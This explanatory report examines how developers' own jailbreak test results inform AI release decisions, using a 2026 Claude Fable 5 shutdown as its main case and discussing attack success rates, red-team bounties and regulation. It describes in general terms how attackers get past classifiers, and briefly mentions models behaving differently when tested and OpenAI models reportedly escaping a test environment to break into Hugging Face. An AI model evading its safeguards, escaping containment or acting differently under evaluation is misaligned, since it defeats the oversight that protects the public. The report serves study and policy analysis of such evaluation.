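# Developer-reported safety test results as evidence for approving AI releases

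## What a jailbreak test result is and who decides on a release

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test each new model before release. Some of these tests concern misuse. A model that finds software flaws for a security team can also find them for a thief, and a model that helps a biology student might also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Developers therefore add safeguards and attack them themselves or pay others to do so. They publish the results, mostly in the system card, the document that reports a model's test results at release.

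These results began to matter outside AI companies in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic cited them as grounds for releasing models with dangerous computer security skills, and the US government intervened in releases by both. There is now a practical dispute over how much weight a developer's own figures deserve in such decisions, and much of it depends on what the figures are.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

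A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers combine several. Anthropic lists safety training, which teaches the model to refuse; classifiers; access controls, which limit who may use what; and offline monitoring, which searches past use for signs of abuse, as safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a very similar combination for GPT-6 Astra.

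A classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, Fable 5's classifiers for computer security work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the blocking boundary has still not reached anything dangerous.

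A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. It can be an oddly worded prompt or a whole program built around the model. No current generative AI system is immune to such misuse, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). Jailbreaks vary widely in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one task or one kind of behaviour, and the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all tasks in a harmful domain, so the attacker can work through an entire operation without having to defeat the safeguards at each step.

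The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on its uplift as well as its breadth. Uplift is how far the model takes a user beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would have been grave, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would give no uplift today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

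The layers make any single number harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on computer security, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure describes the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak section covers the model alone, without the classifiers that guard the product. Anthropic made a related point in a dispute with a researcher, reported by SecurityWeek, when it said that getting past a model's refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers. A figure for the model alone therefore probably understates how hard the whole product is to misuse, but it does not show by how much.

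### How testers arrive at a figure

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the safeguards failed under a stated test procedure. Some developers instead report the share that the model refused. Both figures come from red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers, and the testers have to make a series of choices before they can calculate either one.

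Jailbreak tests begin with a list of harmful tasks. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware, and kept them easy enough that its earlier models could usually do them. If an attacker failed, the likely reason was therefore a refusal or a block rather than the model's lack of skill. A list can also include requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the study that used the set, models had answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, which may reflect the list more than the models.

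The attacks may come from people, programs, or a fixed list of known prompts, and the choice can greatly affect the result. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on Fable 5, run from outside the company, over 7,826 harmful requests. A program that adjusted its approach to the model's replies succeeded in 5.02% of attempts, while fixed, well-known tricks succeeded in 0.04%. OpenAI uses both kinds of attack to test Astra. It notes that attacking programs wrote the prompts on its fixed list to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models are to be expected.

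The testers also set the attackers' time and access. In a public contest on safeguards much like Fable 5's, outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. But they could not rewind a conversation once the classifiers had blocked it, and they lacked the access needed to automate attacks on a large scale. Anthropic's own attacking program could rewind and had up to 400 turns per run. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and testers can only partly control it.

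Then someone has to judge the answers. The crudest method counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock phrase of refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method, on three small, freely downloadable models, with an AI judge that looked at whether the answer was specific and convincing. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by the crude method and 2.7% by the AI judge. Many of the answers neither refused nor helped. Of 50 answers from one model that the researchers read, 31 only restated the request. Even with careful judges, the result depends on how many of them must agree. Franco had five AI models from five companies vote on each apparent success. For two kinds of attack combined, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 4.45% of the time if one vote was enough, 2.72% if four had to agree and 0.82% if all five did.

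Last, the testers report the judgments as a rate or a statement. A rate depends on which attempts are counted. Fable 5 often returned no answer, and leaving out those attempts raises Franco's rate from 5.02% to 9.74%. The value of a statement such as "no universal jailbreak found" depends on who looked, for how long and with what access.

### One invented test, five figures

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 harmful tasks. On every task, each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, regardless of earlier attempts. The testers make one attempt per task, and a judge grades the answers without error. On average, two attempts succeed, and the company reports an attack success rate of 1%. In the table, one testing choice changes at a time while the model stays the same.

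| The one choice that changes | Tasks counted as broken, on average | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| Attackers use only old tricks that no longer work | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Attackers get 90 attempts per task | 119 of 200 | 60% |
| Testers swap 20 tasks for borderline requests that the model answers freely | 22 of 200 | 11% |
| The judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful | 12 of 200 | 6% |

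The jump to 60% follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, which gives the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds if each succeeds with probability p. With p at 0.01, that chance is about 0.60 for 90 attempts and 0.98 for 392. After 90 attempts per task, the company could still truthfully report 1% if it divided the roughly 180 successes by the 18,000 attempts instead of counting the tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

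Real tasks are not all equally hard to unblock. Suppose the 1% average came from 180 tasks that can never be unblocked and 20 that are unblocked one time in ten. Then 90 attempts per task would almost certainly unblock all 20, and the success rate would be 10% instead of the 60% expected if all tasks were equally hard. So a single-attempt rate is not enough to determine how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

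The judge's errors matter most when the safeguards are good, because nearly every answer is then harmless and the judge could wrongly flag any of them as harmful. The errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

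This also happens in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score was based on 392 answers per task, with a task counted as a success if the best answer passed, while the second was based on one answer per task. Nguyen and colleagues gave a small model 50 harmful requests without using a jailbreak. When they made each request once, the AI judge found no harmful answers. When they made each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, although the researchers' own informal reading put the share nearer 42%.

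### What a result may be used to decide

A developer-reported result is one that the company seeking to release the model has produced, commissioned or selected for publication. This includes an outside laboratory's finding that the company chooses to include in the system card. Government bodies also test some models. The two main ones are CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. All of these results can inform a release decision, in which a company or an authority makes a model available, restricts it or withdraws it.

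The company developing a model usually decides whether to release it. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI compiled an internal report on the safeguards, which the system card summarizes for the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group drew on the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The standard they applied was OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on what a model of a given capability requires.

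Approval by an authority is different because the people who must be convinced did not build the product. In mid-2026, US law did not require such approval for AI models. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI then held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

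An authority may also order a company to withdraw a model that is already on sale, or restrict it so tightly that withdrawal follows, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026 after a report of a jailbreak. Evidence for a withdrawal is far easier to produce than evidence for an approval, because one confirmed jailbreak disproves a claim that none exists, while failed attacks, however many, don't rule out that a better attacker would succeed. Whether a particular jailbreak justifies a withdrawal still depends on its breadth and the uplift it gives.

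### Four ways to treat a manufacturer's test data

Authorities in other industries have long had to decide what to do with safety tests run by the firm that wants to sell the product. Their practices fall into four broad types, listed here from most to least trusting of the manufacturer's figures.

- The authority accepts a declaration. Under this arrangement, self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and sells it without prior approval, and the authority checks afterwards. Cars in the United States reach the market this way.
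- It accepts the data subject to audit. A maker of medicines runs its own trials and submits the data, which the regulator may inspect, reanalyse and reject.
- It replaces the data with independent testing, so that an authority or an approved laboratory runs the tests that decide the matter. The US government requires this for many of the encryption products that its agencies buy.
- It sets the figure aside and decides on other grounds. Aviation authorities do not accept a measured failure rate as proof that flight-critical software is safe, and look instead at how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked it.

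There are four main positions on using AI developers' jailbreak figures to decide on a release. Some people would rely on the results that developers publish, with checks after release. Others would accept the developers' data but give an auditor the power to inspect and reject it. A third group wants someone other than the developer to run the deciding tests. A fourth holds that no jailbreak figure, whoever produces it, can settle whether a model should be released.

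## The Claude Fable 5 case, June to July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it down on 12 June, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak and the US government put the model under export controls. Customers regained access on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Anthropic had published detailed results from jailbreak tests at launch, but they mattered far less by 12 June.

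### The evidence at launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic offered only to members of Project Glasswing. That programme gives selected organisations early access so they can find and patch flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's system card, the model with its safeguards off wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials on known bugs in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. UK AISI tested early versions and judged the model capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it was inside them.

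Selling such a model to everyone therefore depended on the safeguards. When nobody tried to evade them, they nearly always worked: in one test of exploit writing they flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over blocked requests. That conclusion fails if attackers can get past the classifiers, and in section 3.3 of the card Anthropic reports how hard it and others found this. The main tests were these:

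| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, some 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Participants in a private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's attacking program | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |
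| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

By far the largest number in the table comes from the public bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable 5's classifier and a detector trained on the same data. Anthropic believes this set of defences is similar to Fable 5's but acknowledges that the two are not identical. The private bounty targeted Fable 5 itself, but it was brief and Anthropic verified the participants, which limited the number of attempts. Participants in both bounties also lacked the automation and rewinding that Anthropic's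 attacking program had.

Anthropic plays down the tasks that this program still got Fable 5 to complete, because they were simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak "on our production system" for more complex and realistic tasks. That wording excludes a realistic task that Trajectory Labs had completed, exploiting a Firefox flaw, because it used the Opus 4.8 stand-in rather than the product.

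Other outside testers had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE could not get the stand-in to complete any of its tasks, though it found that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently. A partner Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5's final safeguards with single harmful requests, and none worked.

UK AISI's result is the most informative of the set because the institute had the final launch version and chose its own methods. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses tools, and they sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete a whole long task. The institute warned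 that these were interim results from a compressed testing window, and that the time its testers needed could not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was already modifying the attack and thought the modified attack might succeed.

Anthropic released the model while that work was still going on. In the same section of the card, it wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic did not specify whether a few answers would count as a failure or only a completed attack would, so it is unclear whether UK AISI's result met that expectation.

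Anthropic gave the public a shorter account in its launch post. It described the safeguards as robust enough for a general release and cited a bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak "in over 1,000 hours of testing". It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But the main text of the post does not mention the two single-task jailbreaks or that the public bounty used Opus 4.8, so someone who read only the post would probably have assumed the 1,000 hours were spent attacking Fable 5.

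### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the week of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to two people familiar with Amazon. By their account, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

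Most of what the public knows about the report's contents comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, described a demonstration in which the model found a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a post on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no added capability.

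This has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had received the kind of help that every model should give defenders. However, Anthropic gave her the report, and Anthropic also made the comparison with the eight other models.

The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of known flaws, because automatic exploit generation is among the things Anthropic said, after the relaunch, that Fable 5's classifiers should stop. By that standard the safeguards failed in this one instance, even if the failure was of no use to an attacker. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls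 with officials that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails. The bypass was a narrow jailbreak, clearly not a universal one, but the officials seem to have thought that was enough.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but received no details of the threat. The formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

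News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not ban the models. It was an "is informed" letter, as a Harvard Law Review essay on the case explains, which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use to tell a single company in private that it needs a licence for a particular export. Access for a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

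Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It again cited its test results, saying that thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had not found a universal jailbreak.

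This was a weak reply to the government. A model without a universal jailbreak can still have a narrow one, and Anthropic had said at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks. The figures showed that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than earlier models, but they were irrelevant to how the company should respond once somebody had bypassed its safeguards. The claim that the US government red-teamed the model before launch also rests on Anthropic's word, since section 3.3 of the system card contains findings from UK AISI but none from a US agency.

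### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter justified the restrictions only by citing laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The fullest explanation on the record came a month later, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Other departments had not reviewed the order, which Kessler said was not required for a letter of this kind. The report of the hearing contains no test result, so nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI had measured anything by 12 June or what it found.

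Officials who spoke anonymously complained mostly about Anthropic's conduct. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said under his own name that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety.

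These officials were not disputing an attack success rate. They thought that Anthropic had reacted badly to a warning.

Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about how to measure the danger. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which other models could produce too. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant, because the danger depends on how capable the model behind the safeguards is, and a small breach is alarming because a larger one might follow. Anthropic's best answer was that the technique had unblocked only probably harmless requests, which the classifiers block as a safety margin. Neither side could show from one report whether a larger breach was likely.

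According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials then insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such guardrails, as many security experts said at the time. More than 100 security experts and other industry figures signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Some of the pressure for controls began before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications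 firm's access when the government asked.

Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and was challenging in court the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* relays an unconfirmed report that Mythos broke into classified NSA systems within hours, citing The Economist's account of a disclosure by Senator Mark Warner. That report concerned the model's skill, not Fable 5's safeguards. A better jailbreak score would not have addressed any of these issues, though it is impossible to tell from anonymous accounts how much each one mattered.

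### The rules that were supposed to apply

Officials also complained that Anthropic had ignored an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before the launch. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, Anthropic went ahead without waiting for a planned clearinghouse that could have approved the release.

The order itself does not support this very well. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does provide for a clearinghouse, but its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Model releases come under a different section, which gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

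- They were to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- They were to design the voluntary framework for up to 30 days of early government access, under which developers could also choose their trusted partners together with the government.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final text also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

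So Anthropic had no procedure to follow on 9 June. It could still have offered the government a month's access to the model, and perhaps it should have. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned date several times and that nobody had objected.

The order also defines covered frontier models by their capability, regardless of their safeguards. It contains no test of safeguards, and a developer's jailbreak results have no formal role in it.

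In practice, the voluntary scheme soon became harder for developers to refuse. The official who spoke to Axios about the Mythos bar said that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an export-control order. In the first days of the Fable 5 shutdown, a person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

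It is doubtful that those tools fit. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the legal basis was "very shaky", because Congress had not written these powers with publicly accessible AI services in mind. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House called the order a significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In August, senators raised concerns about process and transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

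Kessler told Congress that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The public has not seen such standards. The Information reported that in early November, three months after the framework was due, the administration was refusing to release information about it. Developers therefore cannot look up what jailbreak result would satisfy the government.

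### The return of both models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, but by Thursday Politico was reporting that a deal was being negotiated.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not extend these exemptions to Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had determined appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means a product reaching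 someone who should not have it. Anthropic had lifted the computer-security safeguards in Mythos 5, so Lutnick presumably meant mainly controls on who could use it. He also credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which again refers to an evaluation of diversion risks.

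Anthropic's explanation the same day focused much more on safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

That percentage is the block rate for one known technique, after Anthropic had trained a classifier specifically to stop it, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new techniques. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or explain how it graded them. The classifier fell far short of the guardrails that officials had reportedly demanded two weeks earlier. Either the officials dropped that demand or the press accounts had overstated it.

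Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the most important outside evidence in the case if CAISI had published it, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of a government body's opinion, which gives no figures, methods or hours of testing. UK AISI's findings also reached the public through Anthropic, but in the institute's own words and with its own warnings, which makes them considerably more useful.

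If the summary is accurate, CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, which were in place when the government shut the model down. In that case, either CAISI had not finished testing them by 12 June, or its view did not determine the government's decision.

At the same time, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test the two together before a broad release. This goes further than the executive order, which mentions only access to models. Anthropic also promised prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for government testing, and joint work on a voluntary industry standard. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity.

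### Which evidence decided what

Anthropic's own figures were decisive in the release of Claude Fable 5 because nobody else had to agree with them on 9 June. UK AISI's unfinished work was only one more result for Anthropic to weigh.

The shutdown began with outside evidence, a single example found by Amazon's researchers. Roughly 100,000 attempts in the public bounty had not brought it to the government's attention. But the finding alone does not explain an export-control order. A source told Axios that a quick fix or a pause would have averted the order, and the NSA had been asking for controls before the finding. If the administration had trusted the company more, a patch might well have been enough.

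The hardest step to explain is why the government let the models return. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic built a new classifier, CAISI tested the safeguards, and the company made its commitments to the government. Any of these could have been decisive, and the government has not published an assessment that would show which was. The order of the return suggests that the classifier was not the only reason. The government readmitted the version with weaker safeguards, for users it had approved, four days before it let the public use the better protected version.

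## The case for relying on the developer's own published results

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic alone decided that Fable 5's test results were good enough to launch the model. Three days later the government stopped it without publishing any results. People who favour relying on developers' published results prefer how the model was launched to how it was stopped, provided the law punishes false statements and someone checks the product once it is on sale.

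The best argument for relying on a developer's own results is that the developer can learn more about its model than an outside tester can. It can read the model's internal activity, rewind a conversation to retry an attack, and watch how customers use the product. An outside tester with a few days' access sees almost none of this. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks and block them, even though the requirement hurts its relations with customers.

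Developers can also fix problems quickly. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected to be able to block many jailbreaks by adjusting its classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days. If an authority had to approve each adjustment first, known jailbreaks would keep working for longer.

An authority that can refuse a release may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Outsiders still cannot tell how much the US government's other disputes with Anthropic influenced its decision to stop Fable 5. When a developer publishes its test results, critics at least have something to check.

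Most of the named supporters hold only part of this position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a safer future comes from distributing AI broadly and building up society's resilience to it. They compared AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In September 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California laws on AI auditors, arguing that they would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Later that month the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls" (CBS News, *California attorney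 general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Lawyers at WilmerHale described the federal vision that the executives endorsed as favouring self-regulation over government oversight (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, the state's law on AI transparency, is the central figure among legislators. He based it on the work of an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom and led by the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify". Under the bill, large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and would not be liable for the harm their models cause. Wiener ended one message about the bill with "No liability",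 according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

But Anthropic also wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So relying on published results looks more like the compromise that was politically possible than anyone's first choice.

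### How companies use the figures as their own gate

The large developers have written frameworks in which they commit not to release a model that can do certain kinds of harm until its safeguards are adequate. Jailbreak tests provide part of the evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic's report of May 2025 sets out this reasoning at length. The company had to show that its defences against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons met its own ASL-3 standard, which required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic wrote that it could not easily set a numerical target because nobody has solid statistics on the risk that AI helps someone build such a weapon. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that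 others could read the standard more strictly.

Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, since it expected that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In a public challenge, it asked attackers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. However, the challenge used earlier classifiers. Anthropic warned that the ones in the product might be easier to beat because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

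These numbers are useful, and the case for disclosure depends on candid warnings like this one. But it is hard to call this a test that could have blocked the release, because the report gives no minimum number of hours. Anthropic also wrote the standard, interpreted it, organised the tests and concluded that it had passed.

More recent documents differ in what they report and in the judgment that the company drew from it:

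| Developer and model | Jailbreak results published | The company's ground for release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 5% of short tasks completed under automated attack; hours and findings of outside testers; no universal jailbreak | Attackers get no more help than from Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 91.5% of requests refused by the model without its classifiers | Leadership found the safeguards sufficient under the Preparedness Framework |
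| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Changes from the previous model on content-safety tests; no attack success rate | The model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels |

A reader cannot rank the three companies from these results because each measured something different. OpenAI's figure excludes the classifiers, so it was probably not the main basis for a decision about the whole product. Google's framework calls for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches a critical capability level. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of these levels, so a poor jailbreak score would not have blocked its release under that framework.

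Anthropic's attacking program did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5 (4.5% compared with 4.6%), but Anthropic has changed its main claim. It now reports that it has found no "critical" jailbreak, meaning one that gives a real gain in capability, works broadly, and is easy both to discover and to use for harm. This standard may describe the danger better than universality alone, but it is also easier to meet, since a universal jailbreak that is hard to discover would no longer count.

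None of the three companies appears to have announced, before testing, a success rate that would have stopped the release. Outsiders can see some of what each company knew from the published results, but they can't check whether it followed its rule, because the rule leaves that to the company's judgment.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes much of this practice a legal duty. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, review safeguards before a release and use third parties to test them. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish, in a system card or a separate report,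 a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law does not require anyone to use outside evaluators. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none. The law also does not prescribe a jailbreak test or a score.

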